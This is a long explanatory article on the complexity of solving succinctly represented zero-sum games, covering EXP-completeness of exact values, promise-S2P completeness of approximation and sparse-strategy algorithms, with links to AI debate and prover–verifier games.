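# The complexity of equilibria in succinctly represented games, and what it means for AI debate and prover–verifier games

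## What is a succinctly represented game, and what does it mean to solve one?

Game theory is the study of situations in which each participant's outcome depends on what the others do. Textbooks usually present such a situation as a table, with a row for each of one player's options, a column for each of the other's, and payoffs in the cells. A succinctly represented game, or succinct game, is instead described by a short program that computes the payoffs from the players' moves. Many familiar games have this form. The rules of poker, for example, fit on a page or two, but a table of every complete plan for playing it would be too large to write down.

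Computer scientists have studied how hard it is to find good strategies in succinct games since the 1990s. Their results now matter for AI safety because debate and prover–verifier games, two proposals for supervising AI systems more capable than their overseers, are succinct games. Both proposals train AI systems to play a game and rely on them playing well to produce trustworthy answers. The amount of computation needed depends on exactly what one is trying to find, and researchers have studied at least five different goals.

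### Zero-sum games and their value

Suppose two players each write down 1 or 2 without seeing the other's choice. If the numbers match, the row player pays the column player that amount. Otherwise, neither player pays.

| | Column player writes 1 | Column player writes 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row player writes 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Row player writes 2 | 0 | 2 |

This is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss. A pure strategy is one complete plan of play, which here means writing 1 or writing 2. Neither plan works well against an opponent who can predict it. Against such an opponent, a row player who always writes 1 loses 1 every time, and a column player who always writes the same number wins nothing.

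Randomising helps both players. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. If the row player writes 1 with probability p, a column player who writes 1 collects p on average, and one who writes 2 collects 2(1 − p). These amounts are equal at p = 2/3, so the row player then loses 2/3 on average whatever the column player does. By the same calculation, a column player who writes 1 with probability 2/3 collects 2/3 on average whatever the row player does. Neither player can guarantee a better average, so 2/3 is the value of the game and these two mixed strategies are optimal.

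John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every zero-sum game with finitely many strategies has a value. Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues, in *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games*, give the theorem in its usual form. Write M(i, j) for the payment when the row player chooses i and the column player chooses j, and M(P, Q) for the average payment when the players draw their choices from mixed strategies P and Q. Then

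min over P of max over Q of M(P, Q) = max over Q of min over P of M(P, Q) = v.

On the left, the row player commits to P and the column player responds knowing P. On the right, the column player commits first. By the minmax theorem, the two sides are equal, so moving last gives no advantage when both players can randomise.

A nearly optimal strategy is often enough. A strategy is ε-optimal if it guarantees an average result at most ε worse than the value. For example, a row player who writes 1 with probability 0.7 instead of 2/3 can lose 0.7 on average to an opponent who always writes 1. That is 1/30 more than the value, so the strategy is ε-optimal for any ε of 1/30 or more.

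When a game's table is written out in full, linear programming algorithms can find its value in time polynomial in the size of the table. In the example, the row player's linear program is to minimize v subject to p₁ ≤ v and 2p₂ ≤ v, where p₁ and p₂ are probabilities that add up to 1. The linear program for a larger table has the same form, with one probability for each row and one inequality for each column.

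### From a table to a circuit

If the players can instead write any whole number from 1 to 2^10,000 − 1, under the same rule, each number fits in 10,000 bits, about as much as 1,250 characters of plain text. Each player then has nearly 2^10,000 pure strategies, a figure with 3,011 digits. The usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits. The table has nearly 2^20,000 cells. The linear program is still well defined, but it has an unknown for every row, so no computer could store it, let alone solve it.

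The scoring program, by contrast, is tiny. It compares two strings and, if they agree, outputs one of them. It can be written as a Boolean circuit, a fixed network of AND, OR and NOT gates that turns input bits into output bits. The circuit needs fewer than 100,000 gates, and its description fits in a half-megabyte file. In a circuit game, the players' moves are bit strings, and the game is given as a circuit C that computes each entry of the table, so M(i, j) = C(i, j). If the game is not zero-sum, each player has a separate circuit. Schoenebeck and Vadhan (2012) point out in *The Computational Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Concisely Represented Games* that circuit games include essentially every game whose payoffs a computer can calculate efficiently.

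Results about circuit games measure an algorithm's running time against the length of the circuit. If running time were measured against the payoff table instead, linear programming would count as fast even for the game with 2^20,000 cells, where running it is infeasible. Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding the Worst*, defend measuring against the circuit because hardness then reflects a real limit on what players can compute, rather than just the enormous size of the input.

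A game with a huge table can still be easy to solve. The number-matching game, for example, takes only a little algebra instead of a linear program. If the row player writes each number i with probability proportional to 1/i, every reply earns the column player the same amount on average, and the value is 1 divided by the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … up to the largest number allowed. For 10,000-bit numbers that is about 1/6,932. This works because the game's circuit has a simple pattern. Hardness theorems concern methods that must work for every circuit, including circuits built to make any pattern hard to find.

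### Debate and prover–verifier games

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or another AI system, picks the winner. The game is zero-sum because one side's win is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate, argued that honesty is the best strategy if convincing lies are harder to tell than to refute. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) treats every possible text of length n as a move, so each debater has 2^n moves, with n in the hundreds or thousands. Nobody writes out the payoff table, whose rows and columns are the possible texts and whose entries are the judge's verdicts on each pair. If the debaters exchange several messages, a pure strategy must also specify a reply to everything the opponent might write, which makes the table far larger than 2^n by 2^n. When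 the judge is a trained model, its weights may fill hundreds of gigabytes, which is large for a program but negligible compared with the table it defines.

A prover–verifier game pairs a strong, untrusted prover with a weaker verifier. The prover sends an answer with an argument for it, such as a worked solution to a mathematics problem, and the verifier accepts or rejects it. The prover scores when the verifier accepts, and the verifier scores when its verdict is right. Trainers can check the verdict by using problems whose answers they already know. As in debate, the possible texts index the payoff table, and a short scoring rule determines its entries. Both players score when the verifier accepts a correct answer, so the game is not zero-sum in general, and the notion of a single value no longer applies. The solution concept is instead the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which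 neither player gains by switching alone. In a zero-sum game, the Nash equilibria are exactly the pairs of optimal strategies.

### How complexity theory measures difficulty

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the length of the input. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, such as n² or n³ steps on an input of length n. Researchers use P as a rough stand-in for the problems that can feasibly be solved.

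NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that are quick to check. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300, but anyone given a list of 300 names can check it by looking up 44,850 pairs. The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short proofs that are quick to check.

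PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Working out who wins a board game of limited length is a typical example, because a computer can follow one line of play to the end, note the result, and reuse the same memory for the next. A second description of PSPACE matters for prover–verifier games. It is exactly the class of problems that have interactive proofs, as Fortnow (2026) notes in *Open No More*. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a polynomial-time verifier by exchanging messages with it.

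EXP is the class of problems that can be solved in exponential time, meaning 2 raised to some polynomial in n. In NEXP, the exponential-time version of NP, "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long and may take exponential time to check. Each class in the sequence P, NP, PSPACE, EXP, NEXP contains the one before it.

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be quickly translated into it. A fast method for solving it would then give a fast method for solving every problem in the class. A problem is complete for a class if it is hard for the class and also belongs to it, which makes it one of the hardest problems in the class.

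The implications of a completeness result depend on which complexity classes are known to differ. P and EXP have been proved to differ, so an EXP-complete problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, with no unproved assumption needed. The proof uses the task of running a program on its own text for 2^n steps, where n is the length of the text, and giving the opposite of its answer. An exponential-time algorithm can do this by simulation. A polynomial-time program for the task, given a long enough copy of its own text, would finish within 2^n steps and have to give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible. A similar argument separates NP from NEXP.

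Since P differs from EXP, at least one of the steps from P to NP, from NP to PSPACE and from PSPACE to EXP must be a real increase. Most researchers expect that all three are, but this has not been proved. P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Computational Complexity ranked it as the biggest open problem in mathematics. Proving that EXP differs from NEXP is at least as hard, because it would also prove that P differs from NP. If P equalled NP, one could pad inputs with exponentially many blanks and conclude that EXP equals NEXP.

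Events in late 2026 also showed that a result about very large inputs may reveal little about ordinary ones. Many hardness results relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas, takes time exponential in the number of variables n. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it with a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n. OpenAI had announced its own refutation a day earlier. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked out that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which includes every input a computer could hold. Lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis have lost their premise, but EXP-completeness does not depend on it. P ≠ NP remains the majority view. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking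 wine in my kitchen*, lowered its probability from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then raised it to 96% when Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic analogue of the conjecture.

### Five things that "solving" can mean

Solving a game can mean computing its exact value, approximating the value, writing down an equilibrium strategy, playing one good move, or checking whether given strategies are close to equilibrium. For a game given as a small table, these distinctions hardly matter, because one run of linear programming does nearly all of these tasks. For circuit games, the tasks differ in difficulty, and a hardness theorem about one need not apply to the others.

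The number-matching game shows several of the differences. Its exact value is a fraction with more than 10^3,000 digits in lowest terms, too many to print, because every prime in the upper half of the permitted range remains as a factor. An approximation takes one line of arithmetic. In other games, the difficulty goes beyond the length of the answer. Even deciding which side of a threshold the exact value falls on can require exponential time, since computing the exact value of a succinct zero-sum game is EXP-complete.

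Approximating a game's value is a weaker requirement than computing it exactly. In the version that Fortnow and colleagues study, the algorithm receives a circuit, a threshold u and a margin 1/k, along with a promise that the value is either at least u + 1/k or at most u − 1/k, and it has to decide which. Complexity papers scale all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 so that a given margin means the same thing in every game. A debate protocol that aims to leave a wide gap between true and false claims needs only the answer to this question, not the exact value.

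Writing down an equilibrium strategy can require a very long output. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each pure strategy, so a full list for the number-matching game has nearly 2^10,000 entries. Schoenebeck and Vadhan show that every two-player circuit game has an exact equilibrium whose description is at most exponentially long in the size of the circuit, but this bound doesn't guarantee a description short enough to store. Near-optimal strategies can have much shorter descriptions.

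A player who only has to make a move doesn't need to list the probability of every move. To draw a number with the right probabilities in the number-matching game, a player can pick k at random from 0 to 9,999, pick a number i at random from 2^k to 2^(k+1) − 1, keep it with probability 2^k/i, and otherwise start again. This takes a couple of attempts on average and doesn't require writing out the full distribution. Fortnow and colleagues' approximation algorithm also samples from mixed strategies that are far too large to write out. The circuit and a record of the opponent's earlier moves determine every probability, and a sampling routine uses an oracle for NP problems to draw one move at a time. Similarly, an AI debater only has to produce its next message, not list the probability of every message it might have produced.

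Knowing the value of a game is also different from being able to play it well. Imagine a contest in which two players each submit a text and a judge picks the better one, under a rule that treats both players identically. By symmetry, the value is an even chance of winning for each player, but knowing this doesn't help either player decide what to write. But someone who can watch two near-optimal players can estimate the value by averaging the results of many rounds. Debate relies on this kind of observation, since the overseers never compute the value themselves and instead treat the outcome of play as evidence about it.

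Checking a proposed equilibrium is the task that most resembles oversight. Suppose someone provides a pair of strategies, each as a list of moves with probabilities, and claims that neither player can gain more than ε by switching. In a zero-sum game, this would mean that both strategies are 2ε-optimal. A single reply that gains more than ε refutes the claim, but confirming it requires ruling out every such reply, and there may be 2^10,000 candidates. Schoenebeck and Vadhan prove that the problem is coNP-complete for two players, with an argument that needs only one of them. In it, a player chooses between a safe payoff of 0 and the output of a circuit, either 0 or 1, on an input the player picks. Taking the safe payoff is an equilibrium exactly when no input makes the circuit output 1, and deciding whether such an input exists is a standard NP-complete problem. Since a successful deviation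 gains a full point, the result holds for every error ε below 1. If P differs from NP, then no efficient procedure can certify in general that a debater's strategy has no winning answer, even when the strategy is available to read.

The minmax theorem guarantees that optimal strategies exist in all of these games, but it settles none of the five tasks. Outside the zero-sum family, the gap between existence and computation is easy to see in potential games. In these games, a single quantity rises whenever any player switches to a better move. That quantity cannot rise forever, so if players keep improving one at a time, they must eventually reach an equilibrium in pure strategies, where no one wants to switch. This procedure can take exponentially many steps, though, and Ahunbay and colleagues recount that finding such an equilibrium is complete for PLS, a class of local search problems for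 which no one knows a polynomial-time method. Their own result concerns a weaker requirement, that no player has chosen the single worst response to the others. Potential games always have a set of moves that meets it, but finding one is also PLS-complete.

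## Why does the exact value take exponential time to compute?

A computer can find the exact value in exponential time by writing out the whole game. If a circuit of length N computes the payoffs, each player has at most 2^N moves, so the payoff table has at most 4^N cells. The computer can fill in the table by running the circuit on every pair of moves, then find the value by linear programming. *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes* (Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor, 1995) showed that deciding whether the value of a succinct zero-sum game reaches a given threshold is EXP-complete, so no algorithm can compute the exact value in polynomial time for every such game.

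They were studying refereed games, in which two players with unlimited computing power argue opposite sides of a claim about an input, and a polynomial-time judge exchanges messages with each before deciding between them. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, calls the rule behind this result the exact model. If the claim is true, its defender must be able to make the judge accept with probability at least 1/2. If it is false, the opponent must be able to keep that probability below 1/2, even if only slightly. Fortnow and colleagues later gave a shorter proof, which turns the evaluation of a circuit into a game.

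### Turning a circuit into a game

The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a monotone circuit outputs 1. A monotone circuit has AND and OR gates but no NOT gates, and here its inputs are fixed at 0 or 1. Pairing every wire with a second wire that carries the opposite value removes the need for NOT gates and only about doubles the circuit's size.

The column player picks one wire and claims a value for it, and at the same time the row player picks a check. Column w is the claim that wire w carries 1, and column w′ is the claim that it carries 0. As before, the row player pays the column player the amount in the cell, so a negative entry is a loss for the column player.

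The column player mentions only one wire per round, so a single round reveals almost nothing and the checks work on averages. There are m wires, and the column player picks column w with probability q(w). This mixed strategy avoids losing on average if its expected payoff against every row is at least 0, so each kind of row gives a condition on q.

| Part of the circuit | Payoffs in the row (all others 0) | Condition for not losing |
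|---|---|---|
| Each ordered pair of wires u, v | −1 on u and u′, +1 on v and v′ | Every wire gets the same total probability, 1/m |
| Input i with value 1 | −1 on i′ | q(i′) = 0 |
| Input i with value 0 | −1 on i | q(i) = 0 |
| w = u OR v | −1 on w, +1 on u, +1 on v | q(w) ≤ q(u) + q(v) |
| w = u AND v (two rows) | −1 on w, +1 on u; and −1 on w, +1 on v | q(w) ≤ q(u) and q(w) ≤ q(v) |
| Output o | −1 on o′ | q(o′) = 0 |

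Suppose the output is 1. The column player can satisfy every condition by putting probability 1/m on the correct claim for each wire. For example, if an OR gate outputs 1, at least one of its input wires carries 1, so the right-hand side is at least 1/m. The column player therefore never loses on average. The row player never loses anything if it always chooses the output row, so the value is exactly 0.

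Now suppose the output is 0 but some strategy still meets all the conditions. Every input that carries 0 then has q = 0. An OR gate that carries 0 has two wires carrying 0 below it, and an AND gate that carries 0 has at least one, so by working up through the circuit we find that every gate carrying 0 also has q = 0. In particular, q(o) = 0. The equal-weight rows require q(o) + q(o′) = 1/m, so q(o′) = 1/m, which violates the output condition. Every strategy therefore loses on some row, and the value is below 0.

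The equal-weight rows are essential to this argument. Without them, the column player could avoid every awkward question by never naming the output wire.

### An example with three wires

Take a circuit with inputs a = 1 and b = 0 and output o = a AND b. The output is 0, so the value of the game should be negative. The game has six columns and eleven rows, including six equal-weight rows. The table shows one equal-weight row and the five other rows, along with the column player's average result for two strategies. The "true evaluation" strategy puts probability 1/3 on each of a, b′ and o′.

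| Check | a | a′ | b | b′ | o | o′ | True evaluation | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input a is 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input b is 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/11 |
| o requires a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/11 |
| o requires b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1/11 |
| Output is 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1/3 | −1/11 |
| a no heavier than o | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1/11 |

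The true evaluation passes every check except the last one on the circuit, where it loses 1/3. The column player can lose less by spreading the error over several checks. The best strategy puts 4/11 on a, 1/11 on b, 3/11 on b′, 2/11 on o and 1/11 on o′, and loses at most 1/11 on any check.

The column player can't do better than that. The row player can choose "input b is 0", "o requires b" and "output is 1" with probability 3/11 each, and the two rows that penalise putting more weight on a or b than on o with probability 1/11 each. The column player then loses exactly 1/11 on average whichever column they choose, so the value is −1/11. If b were 1 instead, the column player could put 1/3 on each of a, b and o, pass every check, and raise the value to 0.

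### From a written-out circuit to a succinct one

Evaluating a monotone circuit is P-complete, so this construction shows that computing the value is P-hard for games whose tables are written out in full. A proof of P-hardness must use a very simple translation between problems, usually one that needs only logarithmic memory, because a polynomial-time translation could solve the original problem itself. Fortnow and colleagues note that researchers already knew finding optimal strategies was P-hard, but that a proof for the value alone did not seem to have been published.

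The step to EXP is possible because the translation is simple. Any problem in EXP has a program that solves it within 2^k steps, where k is polynomial in the length of the input. The program can use at most 2^k memory cells in that time, so its whole run fits in a grid with one row for each step and one column for each memory cell. Each entry depends only on a few neighbouring entries in the row before, and the rule is the same everywhere. Replacing each use of the rule with a small group of gates turns the grid into a circuit with somewhat more than 4^k wires, whose output is 1 exactly when the program answers "yes".

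This circuit never has to be written out, because a short program can take the number of a wire and compute its position in the grid, the kind of gate that produces it, and the wires that feed that gate. The circuit-evaluation game requires only this information. The column player's move is a wire number plus one bit for the claimed value, or a little over 2k bits. The row player's move is a kind of check and one or two wire numbers, or a little over 4k bits. The payoff circuit looks up the gate in question and compares a few numbers. If the row player's string doesn't encode a check, the payoff is 0, and if the column player's string doesn't encode a wire, the column player loses 1, so neither player benefits from making an invalid move.

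The result is a polynomial-size succinct game whose value is 0 if the program answers "yes" and negative if it answers "no". A polynomial-time method for computing exact values would therefore solve every problem in EXP in polynomial time. When the answer is "yes", the column player's strategy of playing every correct claim with equal probability encodes a complete record of an exponentially long computation.

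The result also holds for zero-sum Boolean games, in which each player sets some true-or-false variables and a single logical formula determines who wins. Ianovski (2014), in *DValue for Boolean games is EXP-complete*, showed this by translating the proof for circuit games.

### A lower bound without assumptions

P and EXP are known to differ, so this intractability does not depend on whether P equals NP. In late November 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported speculation that AI companies were holding back major results, and described what would follow from a proof that P equals NP. Such a proof would make it possible to approximate the value of a succinct game in polynomial time, but computing the exact value would remain intractable.

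By contrast, a lower bound for finding k points in a network that are all connected to one another depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implied that trying every group of k points was close to the best possible method. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), such bounds may still be true even though the hypothesis is false.

The proof that P and EXP differ also shows that some problems can be solved in 4^n steps but not in 2^n, which is stronger than ruling out a polynomial-time algorithm. Suppose the translation turns an input of length n to such a problem into a payoff circuit of length at most n^c, for some constant c. Then any method for computing exact values must take roughly 2^(N^(1/c)) steps on some circuits of length N, since a faster one would solve the original problem within 2^n steps. The exponent grows more slowly than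 N, but the number of steps is still exponential in a power of N.

A faster linear programming algorithm does not help, because it still has to read an exponentially large matrix. This includes the strongly polynomial algorithm that OpenAI released on 24 November 2026, which Kalai (2026) counts among the big advances in the field in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. Earlier methods such as the ellipsoid method were only weakly polynomial, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations could grow with the number of digits in the data (Huiberts, *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*). The new algorithm removes that dependence, but this does not help with the circuit-evaluation game, where every payoff is already just −1, 0 or 1. The EXP-hardness result also rules out a polynomial-time algorithm that works directly from the payoff circuit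 without reading the matrix.

### How small the payoff differences are

Suppose the circuit outputs 0 and the column player still plays the true evaluation, putting probability 1/m on each correct claim. The column player's payoff is then −1/m against the output row and at least 0 against every other row. The column player can therefore guarantee at least −1/m, and the value of a "false" instance lies between −1/m and 0.

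In the succinct version, m is exponential. A program that runs for 2^100 steps produces a grid with 2^200 positions and at least as many wires, so the values for "yes" and "no" differ by less than 10^−60. Distinguishing two averages that differ by δ takes about 1/δ² samples, so someone averaging the results of two perfect players would need to watch around 2^400 rounds to learn which answer was right.

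The true difference can be far smaller than 1/m. Consider a circuit with two inputs that both carry 0, followed by 20 layers of OR gates. Each layer has two gates, except the last, which has only the output gate, so the circuit has 41 wires. Each gate takes both wires from the layer before. If the column player accepts a loss of L on each check, the input rows allow a false weight of L on each input. The OR rows then allow 3L on each wire in the next layer and 7L in the one after, roughly doubling with each layer. At the output, the false weight can reach (2^21 − 1)L, and adding the L permitted on o′ gives 2^21 × L. This total only has to equal 1/41, so the column player need not lose more than about 1/86,000,000, compared with the 1/41 that the true evaluation loses. A succinctly described circuit can have exponentially many layers, and the difference can then be doubly exponentially small.

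Players can play these games nearly optimally without knowing anything about the computation. A column player who picks a wire uniformly at random and always claims that it carries 0 loses at most 1/m on average, whichever row the opponent chooses. A row player who always picks the output row never loses anything. Both strategies are therefore 1/m-optimal, and the value of the game is within 1/m of 0. The exponential difficulty comes entirely from computing the value more precisely than this, so the theorem leaves open how hard it is to approximate the value.

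## How much easier is an approximate solution?

In games where two players each make a single move at the same time, allowing a fixed error, such as 0.1 on payoffs between 0 and 1, moves the problem from EXP down to a class not far above NP. Approximation is easier because every such game has near-optimal strategies that are short enough to write down.

### Short strategies that are nearly optimal

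An optimal mixed strategy may spread its probability over exponentially many moves. In the early 1990s Newman, Althöfer, and Lipton and Young found that a player who accepts a small loss can keep a much shorter list of moves and pick from it uniformly at random. The list may contain repeats. If the opponent has N pure strategies, some list of k moves gives an ε-optimal strategy whenever

k > ln N / (2ε²).

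Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, prove this by drawing the list at random. Suppose the row player draws k moves independently from an optimal mixed strategy. Against any one reply, that strategy's expected loss is at most the value v. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent samples strays from its mean, shows that the average loss over the k draws reaches v + ε with probability at most e^(−2kε²). With N possible replies, the probability that at least one of them causes a loss this large is at most N × e^(−2kε²), which is below 1 when k exceeds ln N/(2ε²). So at least one list of k moves keeps the average loss below v + ε against every reply. The same argument works for the column player.

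For N = 2^10,000 and ε = 0.1, ln N is about 6,931 and the theorem gives a list of about 347,000 moves. If each move is 10,000 bits long, the list takes up about 430 megabytes. Giving the opponent 2^20,000 replies only doubles the length of the list, but reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 makes it 100 times longer.

In some games the list has to grow with ln N. Suppose the row player hides a coin in one of 10,000 boxes, and the column player opens any 5,000 of them and wins 1 if the coin is there. The value is 1/2, and the column player has nearly 2^10,000 possible replies. If the row player's list covers 5,000 boxes or fewer, an opponent who opens those boxes wins every time. Getting within 0.1 of the value takes a list of 8,334 boxes. That is far fewer than the 347,000 that are enough for every game with this many replies.

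A move can also be a whole program, or a debater's network of fixed size. Yao introduced a game in which one player picks a program, the other picks an input, and the second player scores if the program gets that input wrong. Lipton and Young applied their theorem to the player who picks inputs. Their result covers any yes-or-no problem on n-bit inputs, with n large enough. If s is at most 1/(27n) of the circuit size needed to solve the problem on every input, then there is a fixed list of 9s inputs on which every circuit of size s gets at least a sixth of the answers wrong. A single test set can therefore show that every circuit of size s fails, but the theorem gives no quick way to find that set.

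### Two players with one certificate each

The class S2P contains the yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time judge can settle after reading one message from each of two opposed players. Hitchcock (2026), in *Exponential-Size Circuit Complexity is Comeager in Symmetric Exponential Time*, credits it to Canetti and, independently, to Russell and Sundaram, whose definitions differed but turned out to be equivalent. One player wants the verdict "yes" and submits a string y. The other wants "no" and submits a string z. The judge runs a test R on the input x and both strings, which must satisfy two conditions:

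- If the right answer is "yes", there is some y for which R(x, y, z) = 1 whatever z is.
- If the right answer is "no", there is some z for which R(x, y, z) = 0 whatever y is.

In S2P, the player who is right always has a message that beats every possible reply. The class contains both NP and coNP, because the judge can ignore one player and check the other's proof.

Competition also lets the judge settle questions for which neither player is known to have a short proof. Suppose the question is whether the shortest tour of a thousand cities crosses a certain bridge. Each player submits a tour. The judge keeps the shorter one, breaking ties alphabetically, and checks whether it crosses the bridge. The player who is right can submit the shortest tour. The judge doesn't need a proof that no shorter tour exists, because if one did, the opponent could submit it and win.

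*Symmetric Exponential Time Requires Near-Maximum Circuit Size* (Li, 2023) uses the same kind of contest to find a string that a given circuit never outputs. A circuit that turns n bits into 2n bits must miss most 2n-bit strings, but identifying one particular missing string takes an exponentially long computation. Each player submits a short description of that tree-shaped computation. If the descriptions disagree, the judge finds a place where they differ and follows the disagreement down about 2n levels to a leaf, where the correct value is known.

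### Why approximation is complete for promise-S2P

Fortnow and colleagues proved that approximating the value of a succinct zero-sum game is exactly as hard as the hardest problems in promise-S2P. As before, the task is to tell whether the value lies above or below a threshold u, given a promise that it is at least δ away from u. Any answer is acceptable for inputs that break the promise. Promise-S2P is the version of S2P for problems with this kind of promise.

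One half of the proof turns an arbitrary problem in promise-S2P into a game. The column player chooses y, the row player chooses z, and the payoff is the judge's verdict R(x, y, z). If the right answer is "yes", the column player has a move that always earns 1, so the value is 1. If it is "no", the row player has a move that always holds the payoff to 0, so the value is 0. Any method that approximates the value with an error below 1/2 can tell these cases apart. The players don't need to randomise. The difficulty lies in finding the winning message, whereas in the circuit-evaluation game it came from minute differences in value.

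The other half turns the approximation problem into a contest with one message from each player. Each player submits a list of moves long enough to give a (δ/2)-optimal strategy. The judge averages the payoff over all pairs of moves, one from each list, and answers "high" if the average is above u. If the value is at least u + δ, the column player has a list that earns at least u + δ/2 against every row, and therefore against every list of rows, so it can always get the answer "high". If the value is at most u − δ, the row player has a list that holds the average to u − δ/2 or less against every list of columns, so it can always prevent that answer.

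With 2^10,000 moves on each side and a margin of 0.2, each list has about 347,000 moves, and the judge runs the payoff circuit about 120 billion times. This is a lot of work for a judge, but it grows only polynomially with the size of the circuit and with 1/δ.

Lipton and Young had already shown that the problem belongs to a larger class, Σ2P. In Σ2P, the answer is "yes" exactly when some y works against every z, but a "no" answer doesn't need a winning certificate of its own. NP and Σ2P are the first two levels of the polynomial hierarchy. Higher levels alternate "some" and "every" more times, and the whole hierarchy lies inside PSPACE.

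As far as Fortnow and colleagues knew, this was the first natural problem shown to be complete for promise-S2P. They also proved a second problem complete. In it, a circuit describes exponentially many sets of n-bit strings, and the task is to tell whether k of those sets can cover all n-bit strings or whether at least k × n/log n are needed.

### Finding the strategies with an NP oracle

The sparse-strategy theorem guarantees that a short list exists but does not produce one. Fortnow and colleagues also gave a randomised polynomial-time algorithm that uses an NP oracle to find lists for both players. It simulates many rounds of the game between a row player who learns from experience and a column player who replies almost as well as possible.

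The row player learns by Freund and Schapire's multiplicative-weights method. Every row starts with the same weight. When the column player plays j, the row player multiplies the weight of each row i by β^M(i, j), where β is slightly below 1. In the next round, the row player picks each row with probability proportional to its new weight. This shifts probability from rows that would have lost more against j to rows that would have lost less.

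In the two-number game, for example, the row player loses 1 if both players write 1, and 2 if both write 2. We halve the payoffs so that they lie between 0 and 1, and set β = 0.9. The row player starts out equally likely to write 1 or 2, so the column player's best reply is 2. It remains the best reply for the first seven rounds, after which the row player writes 1 with probability 0.68. The column player's best replies then repeat the pattern 1, 2, 1, so two-thirds of them are 1s, as in the column player's optimal strategy. The row player's probability of writing 1 stays between 0.66 and 0.69, close to the optimal 2/3.

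Freund and Schapire proved that this happens in general. Over T rounds, the row player's average loss A exceeds the average loss of the best fixed strategy, chosen with hindsight, by at most ε = 3√(ln n/T), where n is the number of rows. Let P̄ be the average of the row player's mixed strategies and Q̄ the average of the column player's replies. If every reply is a best response, then

v ≤ max over Q of M(P̄, Q) ≤ A ≤ min over P of M(P, Q̄) + ε ≤ v + ε.

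The second inequality holds because the column player earns at least as much by fitting each reply to that round's mixture as by using one reply throughout. The third is the bound on the row player's loss. The outer two follow from the definition of the value. Together, the inequalities show that P̄ and Q̄ are both ε-optimal.

For n = 2^10,000 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 6.24 million rounds. The method sets β to about 0.955, so a row that loses a full point in a round loses 4.5% of its weight.

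The algorithm stores only the payoff circuit and a list of the columns played so far, which together determine the 2^10,000 weights. After 6.24 million rounds, the list takes about 7.8 gigabytes.

The algorithm draws a row with the right probability by treating each row's weight as a number of lottery tickets. Suppose β is 9/10 and every payoff is 0 or 1. After three rounds, a row that has never lost holds 1,000 tickets, one that has lost once holds 900, one that has lost twice holds 810, and one that has lost every time holds 729. A program can quickly check whether a ticket is valid by running the circuit on its row and the recorded columns, then working out how many tickets that row holds. Valid tickets are therefore like proofs in an NP problem, and Bellare, Goldreich and Petrank had shown how to draw such proofs uniformly at random with an NP oracle. Drawing a valid ticket this way selects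 each row with exactly the required probability.

The column player's best reply is harder to find, because its payoff is an average over exponentially many rows. Fortnow and colleagues use a reply within a small amount σ of the best, which adds at most σ to the final error. The algorithm draws a sample of rows from the current mixture. By Hoeffding's inequality again, a sample of polynomial size is very likely to give every column's average payoff to within σ/2, so the column that does best on the sample is within σ of the best reply. The algorithm can use the oracle to find this column. It first finds the highest total that any column reaches on the sample by binary search, and then finds the column itself one bit at a time.

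An unlucky sample could spoil the result, so the algorithm ends by checking it. It has a list of rows sampled from P̄, the list of columns played, and an estimate u of the value. It uses the oracle to test whether any column earns more than u + δ/2 against the list of rows, and whether any row holds the list of columns below u − δ/2. If neither exists, the value lies within δ/2 of u and both lists are δ-optimal. Otherwise the algorithm reports failure and can start again, so it may fail to answer but never gives a wrong answer. ZPP^NP is the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in this way with an NP oracle.

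Approximating the value is complete for promise-S2P, so the algorithm also proves that S2P is contained in ZPP^NP. Cai had already proved this by a different method that approximates the value but does not find the strategies.

The strategies themselves can be useful. Let each row be a circuit of a fixed size for solving logical formulas, and let each column be a formula together with a solution. The column player scores if the circuit fails to find any solution to the formula. If some circuit of that size solves every solvable formula, the value is 0. In that case, with an error of 1/4, the algorithm finds a list of circuits such that, for each solvable formula, at least three-quarters of the circuits find a solution. Running the whole list therefore solves every solvable formula, even if no single circuit on it does.

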